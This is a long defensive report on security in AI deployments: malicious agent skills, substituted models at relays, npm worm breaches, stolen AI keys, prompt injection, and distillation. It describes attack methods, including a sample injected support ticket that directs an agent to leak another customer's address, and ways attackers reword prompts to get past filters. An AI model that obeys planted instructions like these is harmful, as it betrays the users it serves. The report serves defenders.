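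The researchers then repeated the 97 cases with a tool that starts programs directly, without a shell. The planted command ran in 10 cases, compared with 92 in a repeat test with the shell. Only 5.0% of the 200 skills therefore ran the command through a flaw of their own. Agent operators can make this change without waiting for skill authors, who had upgraded or removed the vulnerable dependency in only 1.7% of cases six months after the first scan. Newer models may resist more of these attacks. In a small pilot, GPT-4o refused values that were obviously code, but the team warns that values resembling ordinary arguments can still get through.

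### Controls for skills and tool servers

An approved list comes first because it determines how much the firm has to check. The software firm with coding agents might keep an internal catalogue of 50 skills and tool servers and block the installation of any others. Whoever adds an entry should verify the publisher, since many malicious skills imitated known brands. Public safety ratings won't narrow the choice much. Yang and colleagues found that one of ClawHub's scanners advises against installing 45.8% of the skills it has checked.

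The firm then needs to review each skill's text as well as its code. Reviewers should read the raw file, because a formatted page can hide comments and invisible characters that contain instructions. They should ask whether the skill's stated purpose requires each step. For example, summarising a data file doesn't require uploading it. An instruction to keep something from the user is a good reason to reject a skill. Reviewers should also check any installation commands in the text. Li and colleagues estimate that 910 ClawHub skills had risky installation commands in SKILL.md, compared with 40 that had them in installation scripts.

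Scanners are more useful for a short list than for a whole registry. The most accurate of the six that Yang and colleagues tested missed 7.0% of malicious skills and flagged 6.3% of harmless ones. For 50 candidates, that means about three false alarms, which a person can easily investigate. If one in 1,000 of 50,000 skills were malicious, the same scanner would produce more than 3,000 false alarms and fewer than 50 real detections. Some scanners identified a threat but then classified it as harmless. *SkillScreen* (2026) describes a scanner that sends suspicious text to a human reviewer, but harm found only in the bundled code needs a separate check.

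After a skill passes review, the catalogue should store a hash of the whole folder, and agents should load only that version. The hash doesn't cover files that the skill downloads later, so reviewers should either copy those files into the folder or reject the skill. For a tool server, the firm can save the approved tool descriptions and block the server if they change. Bhardwaj describes an existing tool, MCPShield, that compares hashes to detect changes to server configurations but doesn't check the server's behaviour. The firm can't pin the code that runs on another company's machine, which is a reason to run important tool servers itself.

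Each tool also needs its own account, with only the permissions its task requires. A calendar tool, for example, might be allowed to read one calendar and connect only to the calendar service. The firm can then disable that account without stopping the other tools. Skills normally run with all the access of the person using the agent, which makes a flaw much more damaging. Li and colleagues examined 264 exploitable skills and found that 46% read a secret and used the network in the same code, so one planted command could steal the secret. A text-only skill can't have its own account, because the agent carries out its steps. The firm should therefore run an agent that loads outside skills separately from one that can make payments or publish software.

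A person should approve actions that can't be undone, such as sending money, deleting records or publishing a package. The approval screen should show the actual recipient, amount or command instead of the agent's summary, which a malicious skill could influence. The payment system or tool should enforce the approval so that an agent following a malicious instruction can't skip it. Requiring approval for routine actions too would encourage people to click "yes" without reading.

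Logs should record every tool call, including the full arguments, the account used and the hashes of the skills loaded at the time. Without the hashes, an investigator could see that an agent uploaded a file but not which skill's instructions it had followed. The agent should not have permission to edit the log, and the logging software should remove passwords and keys before saving an entry.

### Detecting change in a hosted model

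Customers request a hosted model by name. Using a dated name, which refers to a particular release, avoids most planned changes, but the provider can still alter the software, hardware or standing instructions around the model. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites infrastructure faults at Anthropic in 2025 that affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at their peak and went undetected for weeks. In the same year, the version of xAI's Grok on the social network X ran with altered instructions three times, which xAI blamed on rogue employees or a bad update.

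Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, checked 189 hosted models every hour for more than four months and found 37 likely changes at seven providers. They sent each model a single letter and recorded the log probabilities it gave to the likeliest first tokens (words or word fragments) of its reply. To compare two batches of replies, they calculated:

S = (1/n) Σ_i |a_i − b_i|

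Here a_i and b_i are the average log probabilities of token i in the two batches, and n is the number of tokens. These averages fluctuate even when nothing has changed, so the tester repeatedly shuffles the replies into two random groups and counts how often they give an S at least as large as that of the original batches. If they rarely do, the model or something around it has probably changed.

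Hourly tests would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. But a test that wrongly reports a change 5% of the time would produce about 438 false alarms a year, so a customer would need a stricter threshold or a second test to confirm each result.

Many providers don't return log probabilities, but the team's 2026 method needs only the text of the replies. It uses prompts for which the model's top two tokens are almost equally likely, so a tiny change in the model can noticeably alter how often each one appears.

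Neither method shows whether a change matters to the customer, so the customer also needs a regression test. The test can use the same kind of fixed prompt set as the hospital's tests of new weights, but should also include requests the model must refuse and tools it must not call. The customer runs it before adopting the model, on a regular schedule afterwards, and whenever the provider announces a change, using the same settings and scoring each time.

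The prompt set has to be large enough to separate a real decline from chance. Suppose a model normally passes 95% of the prompts and falls to 90%. With 50 prompts, that drop means two or three extra failures, which could easily be luck. With 400, it means about 20, which would be very unlikely without a real change.

A contract can give the customer time to run these tests. It should require notice before the provider changes or retires a dated version, a period when both the old and new versions are available, and prompt notice of faults that affected the customer's requests. It should also define "change" to include edits to standing instructions or safety filters and the substitution of a compressed copy of the model. Small customers may be unable to negotiate such terms, but they can compare providers' published policies and keep a tested alternative ready.

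### Relays that resell model access

A relay, or router, forwards requests to model providers as a gateway like LiteLLM does, but someone outside the customer's organisation runs it. Customers use relays to get lower prices, to reach several providers through one interface, or to use models that aren't sold in their country. The connections on both sides of the relay are encrypted, but an ordinary relay decrypts the traffic passing through it, so it can read passwords in a request, substitute a cheaper model or alter the reply.

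*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied intermediaries that don't disclose which services they use and found 17 of them in use across 187 academic papers. Individuals with no transparent identity operated 15 of the 17. The team tested three intermediaries in detail, and 11 of the 24 models these three offered failed a test designed to recognise a model from its answers. On a set of medical questions, Gemini-2.5-flash scored about 84% through Google's own API and about 37% through the three intermediaries.

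More recently, *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 relays selling GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5 with the official services. Answers differed noticeably at seven of the ten cheaper relays and two of the ten that charged the official price or more. With so few relays, the difference between the price groups could be chance (p = 0.07). At the worst relay, Claude Opus 5 answered 41% of the questions correctly, against 100% through the official service. When the team retested 35 combinations of relay and model 11 to 18 days later, seven had moved into or out of the group with noticeable differences, so a single test before signing up is not enough.

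Agents face a greater danger because they act on the replies they receive. Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, tested 28 paid and 400 free routers and found nine that inserted malicious code. Another 17 touched cloud credentials that the researchers had planted as bait, and one stole cryptocurrency. Wu and colleagues found no malicious insertions in 3,332 replies, but the two results are compatible. If about 2% of relays insert code, a sample of 20 relays would include none that do so about two-thirds of the time. Wu and colleagues' requests also involved no secrets or running tools, which some attacks may need as a trigger.

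*Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) warns that these attacks work best when agents have the most autonomy. Liu, Shou and colleagues also set up poorly secured decoy routers and observed 401 coding sessions already running in a highly autonomous mode.

The simplest control is to buy directly from the provider or through a channel the provider recognises, and to block connections to other model services. An organisation that must use a relay should keep credentials out of its prompts and check every tool call before running it. Four relays in Wu and colleagues' study returned tool calls even though the requests had banned them, so the software that runs the tools should enforce the ban itself and reject any call it can't verify.

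A more secure relay design puts decryption inside a hardware enclave, a protected part of a processor that the machine's operator can't read. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describes such a relay, which blocked all four attacks in the paper's tests. The customer must still trust the provider at the other end.

### What a customer can verify

A customer can test whether a relay behaves like the official service, but can't prove which model produced a given answer. *KBF* (2026) describes a test based on questions near the limit of a model's knowledge. The test detected all 155 substitutions that would have saved a relay money, and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself.

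Substitution is harder to detect when only some requests go to another model, which *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) calls mixed routing. In simulations by Wu and colleagues, replacing every GPT-6 Astra answer with one from GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper related model, always triggered their test, but replacing a quarter of the answers triggered it only 4% of the time.

Different answers don't prove that the host has substituted another model, because added instructions or stricter refusal rules can also change the answers. Customers who buy a closed model directly from its developer have no independent copy to compare it with, so they can only check whether the model has changed since an earlier test. With an open-weight model, customers can also compare the hosted version with a copy they run themselves.

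| Question | What the customer can check | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Has the model changed? | Repeated tests with fixed prompts | The cause, and changes that affect only rare requests |
| Does a relay supply the advertised model? | Repeated comparison with the official service | Which model answered, especially under mixed routing |
| Did the reply respect limits on tools? | Every tool call that comes back | Whether the model or the relay caused a violation |
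| Is the bill correct? | Token counts for identical requests, and the account balance | Whether the service really processed the extra tokens |
| Did anyone keep or read the data? | Contract terms and independent audits | Copies that leave no trace in the replies |

A correctly calculated bill can still rest on a token count the customer can't verify. Five relays in Wu and colleagues' study reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for identical requests. The researchers could check one of these relays' charges against the account balance, and it had billed for the extra tokens at exactly its listed prices. The extra tokens might have been hidden instructions or false accounting, and the customer couldn't tell which.

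## Tracing and containing a breach at a supplier

When a customer learns that a component was compromised, it has to find out quickly whether it installed or used the component, on which machines, and what the component could read there. The customer must then replace any passwords and keys the component could read.

Users of Tensorlake faced these questions on 8 October 2026, after an attacker published a malicious version (0.5.144) of its npm package. Tensorlake is a cloud platform where developers run AI agents and AI-generated code in sandboxes. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026), researchers detected the malicious version about 11 minutes after publication. The package averages 12,000 downloads a week, or about 13 in 11 minutes, but the malicious version stayed available for some time after it was detected.

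The attack also began before those 11 minutes. The Hacker News' *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (2026) reports that the first malicious change to Tensorlake's public source code came at 01:20 UTC on 7 October, more than 25 hours before the security company Socket published its warning, *TensorLake npm SDK Compromised in ChainDrop Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Attack* (2026).

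The malware ran during installation, before a developer had used any of Tensorlake's functions. Tensorlake's sandbox isolates the agents and code that run on the platform, but the package installs on the developer's laptop or build server, outside the sandbox. There the malware searched for npm and GitHub tokens, cloud and SSH keys, browser data, and the settings files of AI coding tools. It also tried to publish infected versions of any packages the victim maintained, like other worms in the Shai-Hulud family, including the one that spread through TanStack.

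### What a bill of materials can answer

A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a system's components. A software bill of materials (SBOM) gives each component's name, version and supplier, and shows which components depend on which. A company that keeps an SBOM for every application can search them all for Tensorlake 0.5.144 within seconds.

CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), written with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from other countries, replaced a 2021 American list of what an SBOM must contain. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* notes that the new guidance also covers AI software and software that customers rent as a service. GRC Report's *CISA Updates Software Bill of Materials Guidance to Expand Supply Chain Transparency* lists the new required fields,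 which include the algorithm used to hash each component and the "generation context", the stage at which a tool produced the SBOM. In a breach, a hash can distinguish two files with the same version number, as in the Trivy attack. The generation context shows whether the SBOM was made before the build, in which case it may omit something the build installed.

The two main formats for a software bill of materials are SPDX and CycloneDX. Recent versions of both can also describe models and datasets, so either can be used for an AI bill of materials (AIBOM). CISA and the G7's cybersecurity group published voluntary minimum contents for AIBOMs in May 2026, arranged in seven clusters, according to SamSearch's *CISA and G7 Issue New Guidance on AI Software Bill of Materials*. The table shows what an AIBOM needs to record to be useful in a supplier breach.

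| Component | What to record | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Digest of each file, publisher, and the model it was adapted from | Which deployments run weights from this publisher? |
| Adapter | Digest, and the model it modifies | Which models behave differently because of it? |
| Dataset | Version, supplier, and every model trained on it | Which models learned from the poisoned data? |
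| Prompt | Version, and the applications that use it | Which applications followed the altered instructions? |
| Hosted service | Provider, dated model name, and the data sent to it | What could an intruder at the provider have read? |
| Skill or tool server | Hash of the folder or tool descriptions, and the account it uses | Which agents loaded it, and with what access? |

Neither kind of list shows everything a component could read. An SBOM might show that a build job installed Tensorlake's package, but not that the job also held a key to the company's cloud account. The company needs a separate record of which credentials each machine and automated job holds. This record should give each credential's name and owner but never the secret itself, because storing the secrets together would let an attacker steal them all at once.

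### What the lists miss

Indirect dependencies are easy to miss. *Don't Revoke That Token Yet* (Marinho, 2026) examines an August attack on keyv, a JavaScript library for temporary storage. Very few victims had chosen to install keyv. Many had it because ESLint, a popular code checker, depends on it through two other packages. A list of only the packages that developers chose would omit keyv, but a full lockfile would include it.

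Developer laptops are a larger gap, because SBOMs usually describe the software a company ships or runs, not its engineers' machines. In Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026), the research company Bloom Security estimates that AI agents install nearly 350 packages a month on a developer's machine, not counting dependencies. If the software firm with coding agents had 40 engineers, the agents would install about 14,000 packages a month, usually without anyone reviewing them.

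Some harmful code arrives only when a program runs. The malicious release of telnyx in March fetched its main payload from the attackers' server after a program loaded the package, as Help Net Security's *TeamPCP strikes again* (2026) describes, so an SBOM could list the package but not the payload. In the keyv attack, the malware could run without the package being installed. The project's source code included settings for Claude Code and VS Code, two tools for writing software, which started the malware when someone opened the folder. A security engineer who opened a copy of the code to investigate the attack could have infected their own machine.

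A search therefore has to go beyond the bill of materials to lockfiles, laptops, build logs and records of outbound connections. If all installations pass through a private mirror, its download log is probably the best single source. Build logs matter because many build machines exist for only a few minutes and may be gone before anyone can inspect them.

### The response in order

1. Stop new installations. Block the malicious version at the mirror, and pause any automated builds and coding agents that could install it.
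2. Disconnect every affected machine from the network, but leave it switched on, because its memory may contain evidence.
3. Preserve the evidence. Copy the malware's files without running them, and save build, cloud and repository logs before they expire. The keyv malware recorded when it started, which helps to date the exposure, but part of it deleted itself after 24 hours.
4. From a clean machine, revoke and replace every credential the component could read, whether or not there is evidence of theft. Marinho starts with npm tokens, to stop the worm spreading. Issuing a new key is not enough if the old one still works.
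5. Look for use of the stolen credentials, such as unfamiliar logins, unexpected package releases, and accounts or keys created since the malware ran. Both the keyv and Tensorlake attacks used public GitHub repositories with the description "Shai-Hulud: Here We Go Again".
6. Rebuild the affected machines from known-good versions. Cleaning them is riskier, because the malware may have left something that nobody has identified.
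7. Notify everyone owed notice, including customers, people whose data the attackers took, and users of any package the worm republished. Lawyers should be involved from the first step, because legal deadlines can start before the investigation ends.

The sixth step requires care about what counts as known-good. Akamai, a security and cloud company, found that the worm in the May attacks added startup instructions to Claude Code and VS Code that survived the removal of the package. Restoring an infected project folder could therefore infect a rebuilt machine. The newest release of a package may also be unsafe if the attackers still have access to the project. According to SANS, a security training organisation, LiteLLM stopped publishing on 25 March and resumed only after a forensic audit led by the security company Mandiant. Until such an audit is complete, a version from before the attack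 is usually the better choice.

### Why isolation comes before revocation

In the Tensorlake breach, revoking a stolen token immediately, as most security teams would, could have destroyed the victim's files. The malware left a monitor on the machine that repeatedly used the stolen GitHub token to contact GitHub. If the token stopped working, the monitor would run a command supplied by the attackers. Mishcon de Reya describes this as a way to wipe the victim's home directory, which holds the user's own files. The Hacker News calls a destructive result likely but not certain, since the attackers choose the command.

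Disconnecting the machine first should prevent this. In the keyv attack, the monitor contacted GitHub every 60 seconds and acted only if GitHub returned an error, as it does for a revoked token. Marinho points out that a disconnected machine receives no reply, so the monitor does nothing. Disconnecting also stops the malware from sending out more data. The Tensorlake malware used the same two file names as the keyv malware, so its monitor probably works the same way. A later version could treat a lost connection as the trigger, but offline backups would limit the damage in either case.

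Marinho and Mishcon de Reya both recommend removing the monitor before revoking any credentials. This is the safest order if somebody might reconnect the machine. If the machine will stay offline until it is rebuilt, the team can revoke them before cleaning it. But the team first needs to isolate every machine where the malware ran, because the same token may be on several of them and revoking it could trigger the monitor on any that are still online.

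Waiting is also risky, because the thief can use the token until somebody revokes it. If the team can't find all the affected machines within minutes, it has to compare the possible losses. A token that can publish software to thousands of customers is worth revoking immediately, even if that destroys the files on one laptop. If the token can read only one unimportant repository, it makes sense to spend an hour finding the machines first.

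### One missed credential at Grafana Labs

Replacing almost all of the exposed credentials may not be enough. Grafana Labs, which makes software for monitoring computer systems, ran the malicious TanStack code on its build machines on 11 May 2026. It replaced the credentials it believed the malware had exposed, but missed one. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) shows what followed:

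- 60 hours after the malware ran, an attacker made a first malicious change using a stolen credential. About six hours later, they began downloading the company's repositories.
- On 15 May the attacker published a ransom demand. The security team learned of it the next morning, just over two days after the first malicious change.
- The team confirmed the compromise on the evening of 16 May, and needed almost 30 more hours to replace or suspend every credential the attacker might have reached.

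The attacker copied all of Grafana Labs' repositories, including private ones that contained business contacts. The company refused to pay. Mandiant found no evidence that the attacker had altered the code delivered to users, and Grafana Labs reports no unauthorised access to customers' production systems.

Like the Trivy team in March, Grafana Labs thought it had finished. Trying every old credential to confirm that it fails is a better test of completion, but this still requires a full list of the credentials the malware could read.

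### Resale of stolen AI keys

Removing a malicious package doesn't recover the credentials it has already copied. CloudSEK, a security company quoted by Business Standard, warns that these can stay usable for weeks or months after the package disappears. Telnyx, which attackers poisoned three days after the LiteLLM attack, may be an example. Researchers at Endor Labs think the attackers most likely used a publishing token that the LiteLLM malware had stolen.

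Stolen keys to AI services are particularly easy to turn into money. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a market in "transfer stations", relays that sell access to AI models far below the official price. Many can charge so little because they add stolen keys to the pool they use for customers' requests, and the provider bills the keys' owners. Many providers set no usage limit by default and bill only at the end of a billing period, so an owner may not notice until the charges are very large.

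In one of Unit 42's cases, attackers connected stolen credentials to a transfer station within minutes and ran up nearly $1 million in charges before anyone stopped them. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* mentions a loss of nearly $1 million, possibly the same one, along with losses of $600,000 and $25,000. The credentials in Unit 42's case had been exposed by accident, not stolen by a malicious package, but Unit 42 reports that attackers now also steal AI keys through infected npm packages. It warns that the Shai-Hulud attacks could supply transfer stations for years.

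A spending limit caps the loss even before anyone discovers the theft. If a key has a limit of $500 a day, a thief who uses it for 30 days can cost its owner at most $15,000. Unit 42 also recommends short-lived keys, alerts for unusual use and, where possible, making keys work only from the company's own network. That last restriction would make a stolen key useless to a transfer station.

These limits are weaker if the attacker steals a privileged developer account, because that account may be able to remove spending limits, turn off alerts and create new keys. Replacing only the stolen password would leave those new keys working, so the team should also revoke every key created since the malware ran and check that the limits are still in place.

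### The Mercor breach

Mercor recruits experts to produce training data for AI companies. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta among Mercor's customers. Mercor confirmed in April that the LiteLLM attack had affected it.

Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter to affected experts dated 25 June, gives the clearest account of the timing. An intruder had access to some of Mercor's systems between 24 and 30 March and downloaded personal information. The intrusion therefore continued for days after PyPI quarantined the malicious LiteLLM releases on 24 March. The letter clearly attributes the breach to the LiteLLM malware, although it mistakenly calls LiteLLM a code scanning tool, a description that fits Trivy better.

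The size of the breach is less certain. Mercor (2026) says that the breach affected sensitive information about only "a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts, and that it has no evidence of fraud. Even 0.1% of those experts would be nearly 5,000 people. Lapsus$, an extortion gang, claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of data, including source code and database records, but Mercor has not confirmed this. According to Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*, Meta ended its work with Mercor after the breach, and Mercor denies the allegations in several resulting lawsuits.

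A Mercor customer that searched its own systems for LiteLLM might have found nothing, even if Mercor held its data. The customer's inventory therefore needs to record what data each supplier holds, as well as what software it provides. When a widely used component is compromised, the customer can then ask the suppliers holding its most sensitive data whether they used the component, instead of waiting three months for a letter.

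### Measures to test in an exercise

An organisation can practise this response with a harmless package. The organiser chooses one already present in several places, such as an application, an engineer's laptop, a build job from the previous week and the indirect dependencies of another application. The organiser then tells the team that the package is malicious, but not where it is.

The time to list affected systems runs from the announcement until the team has found every copy. A team that finds nine of ten copies in an hour has not finished, because the tenth may be on the machine with the most powerful key.

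The team should measure the time it takes to replace all exposed credentials up to the point when the last old one stops working. Suppose the malware could read 200 credentials and the team has a 99% chance of correctly replacing and disabling each one. If the errors are independent, there is an 87% chance that at least one old credential still works. Replacing credentials can interrupt services, so the team might practise on a copy of one important system first, then on the system itself.

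To estimate the share of systems its inventory covers, the organisation needs a list of machines from another source, such as network or payroll records. It can pick machines at random from that list and check whether the inventory includes each one and correctly describes its software and credentials. If 45 out of 50 pass, the estimated coverage is 90%, but the true figure could plausibly be from 78% to 97%. The sample should include laptops and build machines, or the estimate will be too high.

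Attackers' speed suggests a target of 24 hours for finding and replacing every exposed credential. That would have been fast enough at Grafana Labs, where the thief first used a stolen credential after 60 hours, and at telnyx, which was attacked three days after LiteLLM. It would have been too slow against the transfer station that used stolen credentials within minutes, so AI keys need spending limits before a breach happens.

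## Controls against external adversaries and what they miss

External adversaries' options depend on what the deployment exposes. Ordinary software mostly exposes servers and login pages. An AI deployment also exposes the model's answers and any outside text the model reads.

### What an outsider can reach

Most organisations know their public endpoints, the addresses where a website, chatbot or API accepts requests. They are less likely to know about every inference server (a program that loads a model and answers requests to it) or administration console, because an engineer can start one for a test and forget it. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025) searched the internet for 15 popular frameworks and found 320,102 public services. Many allowed critical operations without authentication, and over 40% of endpoints used plain HTTP, which is unencrypted. Some operators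 meant their services to be public, so the total overstates the number exposed by mistake.

An early 2026 scan, SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, looked at servers running Ollama, a program for running open-weight models on one's own machine. According to the study, these servers lack the central monitoring and abuse prevention of a commercial platform. A stranger may therefore be able to use one without anyone noticing.

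An outsider who can use an inference server without authentication can run up the electricity bill. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) warns that an attacker may also be able to copy or poison the server's models. Some workflow tools include a function for running code, which gives the attacker control of the whole machine. A configuration file left on a public web server can reveal the organisation's keys for other AI services.

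Outsiders can also reach a model through what it reads. *Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025) divides a model's input into parts that include the user's request, earlier conversation, retrieved documents, and the descriptions and results of tools. Someone who controls one part can add to the input without being able to read or replace the rest. A hospital's model may have no public address and still read referral letters that outsiders wrote. The list of exposures should therefore include every place where an outsider can write text that the model will later read.

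An AI system's responses can also help attackers, because error messages can reveal how the system works and confidence scores are useful in several attacks on models. NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), written with the FBI, CISA and agencies from four other countries, recommends that an API return only the data a task requires. This makes it harder for honest customers to notice a changed model, since a cautious provider would withhold the log probabilities that help them do so.

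### Closing services and strengthening logins

Taking a service off the internet is better than securing it while it stays online, because outsiders can't guess the password of a server they can't reach. An inference server usually needs to accept connections only from the application that uses it. A firewall with an allow-list, one of the measures in the NSA guidance, can enforce this.

The organisation first has to find the servers. It should scan its own addresses from outside, because an internal inventory will omit whatever people forgot to record. An ordinary scanner may not recognise what it finds, since many AI programs are newer than its database. Yang, Zheng and colleagues built an open-source scanner with rules for more than 75 AI components.

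Services that must stay reachable need strong authentication. The NSA guidance recommends phishing-resistant multifactor authentication, which usually means a hardware key or passkey that works only with the genuine website. An employee who lands on a fake login page can't give away this kind of login, as they could a password or a six-digit code. Administrators should also work from separate, locked-down computers.

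Authentication has two gaps that matter here. The system normally issues a session token after a login, and anyone who steals the token can skip the login. A public chatbot also has to accept strangers, so a login can identify an account but doesn't show that its owner means well.

### Patching

Exploited bugs were the entry point for 31% of the breaches in Verizon's data, so prompt patching prevents a large share of external attacks. But patching protects a system only against flaws that somebody has reported and the developer has fixed, and only after the operator installs the fix.

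The operator has to know which version is running and whether it is affected. This is often hard with AI software. Yang, Zheng and colleagues give the example of llama.cpp, a program for running models, which identifies its releases by build numbers such as b7824. Other projects use development labels such as 2.3.dev, or a "latest" label that moves from release to release. Vulnerability scanners designed for ordinary version numbers may fail on these or compare them wrongly, and so report a vulnerable server as safe. Recording the exact build and its hash at installation removes the uncertainty, provided someone also follows the project's own security notices.

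Patching conflicts with dependency cooldowns, which can delay a fix for a flaw that attackers are already using. The choice between them should depend on how exposed the machine is. An internet-facing server with a flaw under active attack needs the fix the same day, after someone has confirmed that the release is the one the project announced. On a machine that no outsider can reach, the same update can usually wait. If neither choice looks safe, the organisation can take the server offline until the cooldown ends.

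### Prompt injection and the weakness of filters

In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into text that a model reads, and the model follows them. The attacker may type them into a chatbot directly, or plant them in an email, web page or document that the model will read while doing a task for someone else. The attack works because the model receives its developer's instructions, the user's request and the outside text as one sequence of words, and cannot reliably distinguish the instructions it should follow from those it should ignore.

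An attacker could submit a ticket about a late parcel to the customer support agent from the Australian scenario, ending with an instruction to look up another customer's address and include it in the reply. The attacker can't open the account database, but the agent can. If the agent complies, it is what computer scientists call a confused deputy, a program that misuses its authority on behalf of someone who has less.

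*Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba et al., 2026) follows a widely used list of AI risks that puts prompt injection and supply chain vulnerabilities in separate categories. Prompt injection exploits how a system handles input, whereas a supply chain attack exploits the fact that the system runs code from elsewhere. A malicious tool description belongs to both categories because it is an injection that arrives inside a trusted component.

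A filter is meant to detect hostile text before the model acts on it. It may be a list of suspicious phrases or a second model trained to spot attacks. Filters stop copied and careless attempts, but an attacker who gets blocked can reword the instruction, translate it or split it between two documents, then try again. If a filter stopped 99% of attempts (an invented figure), an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of getting at least one through. A real attacker would do better by learning from each failure and reusing whatever works.

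Tests of filters against jailbreaks, in which users persuade a model to break its own rules, give some idea of how well filters might work against prompt injection. The two attacks differ, but in both cases the filter must recognise hostile requests that can take endless forms. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a filter that examines both sides of a conversation. When people tried to defeat it, it cut successful jailbreaks by more than half, but it needed 50% more computing power. Anthropic then reduced this overhead by having a lighter filter screen everything and pass only suspicious exchanges to a more accurate one. Cutting successful attacks by half is useful, but it does not justify letting an agent issue refunds unsupervised.

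### Limiting what an agent can do after reading untrusted text

The alternative is to assume that some injections will succeed and make sure the agent lacks the authority to carry them out. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, sets out a design of this kind. Each person or agent that delegates a task can pass on some of its permissions but never add to them. If A₁ to Aₙ are the sets of permissions along the chain, the last agent's authority is:

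A = A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ … ∩ Aₙ

The symbol ∩ means that only permissions found in every set are kept. In the support example, the customer who wrote the ticket may see only their own account. The agent can normally access every account, but while it works on that ticket, it can access only that customer's. The planted line still reaches the model, and the model may try to follow it, but the database rejects requests for other accounts.

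Permissions may also need to change during a task. Reading a confidential file and sending an email are both reasonable actions for an office assistant, but an assistant that does both could leak the file. Tallam's design therefore tracks what the agent has read and can block outside messages for the rest of the session. A conventional access system that checks each request separately would allow both steps.

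CaMeL, an earlier design that Tallam discusses, works out the steps of a task from the user's trusted request before outside text can influence them. If the user asks the agent to send the meeting notes to a colleague, the plan is to find the notes, find the colleague's address and send the email, and a hidden instruction in the notes can't add a fourth step. The system still has to check the data that goes into each step, because an attacker who can change the address book could redirect the email without changing the plan.

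The ClawHub experiment described earlier shows the effect of limiting an agent's actions: planted commands ran in 92 cases when the agent had a shell, and in 10 after the shell was removed. This result can't be compared directly with Anthropic's because the attacks and systems were different. But an attacker can often get past a filter by rewording a command, and rewording would not have restored the agent's shell.

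Tallam's broader design has less evidence behind it. In a trial version, the limits on delegated authority held every time, and each decision took a few millionths of a second, so speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. Tallam has not yet tested the full system against attacks on a working agent.

These limits also make agents less useful. Someone who tells an assistant to "deal with whatever this email asks" wants it to take instructions from outside text, which the design prevents. The assistant can propose the action and ask for approval, but that takes time. The limits also don't stop a hostile web page from making a summary false, since writing a summary is within the agent's authority. Filters and a person who checks the source are still useful there.

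### Copying a model through ordinary queries

An outsider can also copy many of a model's capabilities without access to its weights, through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A competitor can distill the model through the public API, with requests that look like any other customer's.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models on a large scale, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and over 16 million exchanges. It attributed more than 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

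Several signs revealed the campaigns:

- Groups of accounts sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times and shared payment methods.
- Variations of one prompt arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.
- Some prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer it had already completed, which is valuable for training another model.
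- Details attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot employees.
- When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

Most of these signs appear only when someone compares many accounts. The campaigns averaged about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy customer could easily exceed. Later activity was spread more thinly. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, more than 4,000 users sent OpenAI's models 16,000 extraction requests over two days in July 2026, or about four each. A per-user limit low enough to stop those requests would make the service useless to ordinary customers.

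Limits on each account still stop a single user from repeatedly guessing passwords or running up a huge bill. Against a coordinated campaign, the provider has to apply limits to groups of accounts that share payment details, addresses or patterns of use. This is difficult when the requests come through resellers. Anthropic found one network of more than 20,000 accounts that mixed extraction with unrelated customers' requests. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that a September 2026 advisory from the three agencies describes companies that automatically switched to another access route when a provider blocked one.

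The attribution deserves some caution. It rests largely on Anthropic's own records, and Anthropic competes with the companies it names and campaigns for export controls against China. Moonshot has denied that its Kimi K3 model came from distillation. OpenAI is unsure whether a single group was behind everything it saw in July.

Providers have since concentrated on protecting the model's hidden reasoning, the steps it writes before its answer. OpenAI sends this reasoning to customers in encrypted form, and the customer's software returns it with the next request so that the model can continue. Some of the July operators took the encrypted text from one conversation and asked a model in another to decode it. The service decrypted the text for them, so they did not have to break the encryption. One of OpenAI's fixes stops a person from replaying another user's encrypted reasoning to recover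 its contents, and it does so without having to recognise suspicious wording.

The combined measures seem to work well. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports a test in which automated attackers adapted to the defences. The attackers' average success rate was 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with the new ones. OpenAI changed the model's training, the filters and the API protections, so the result doesn't show how much the filters alone achieved.

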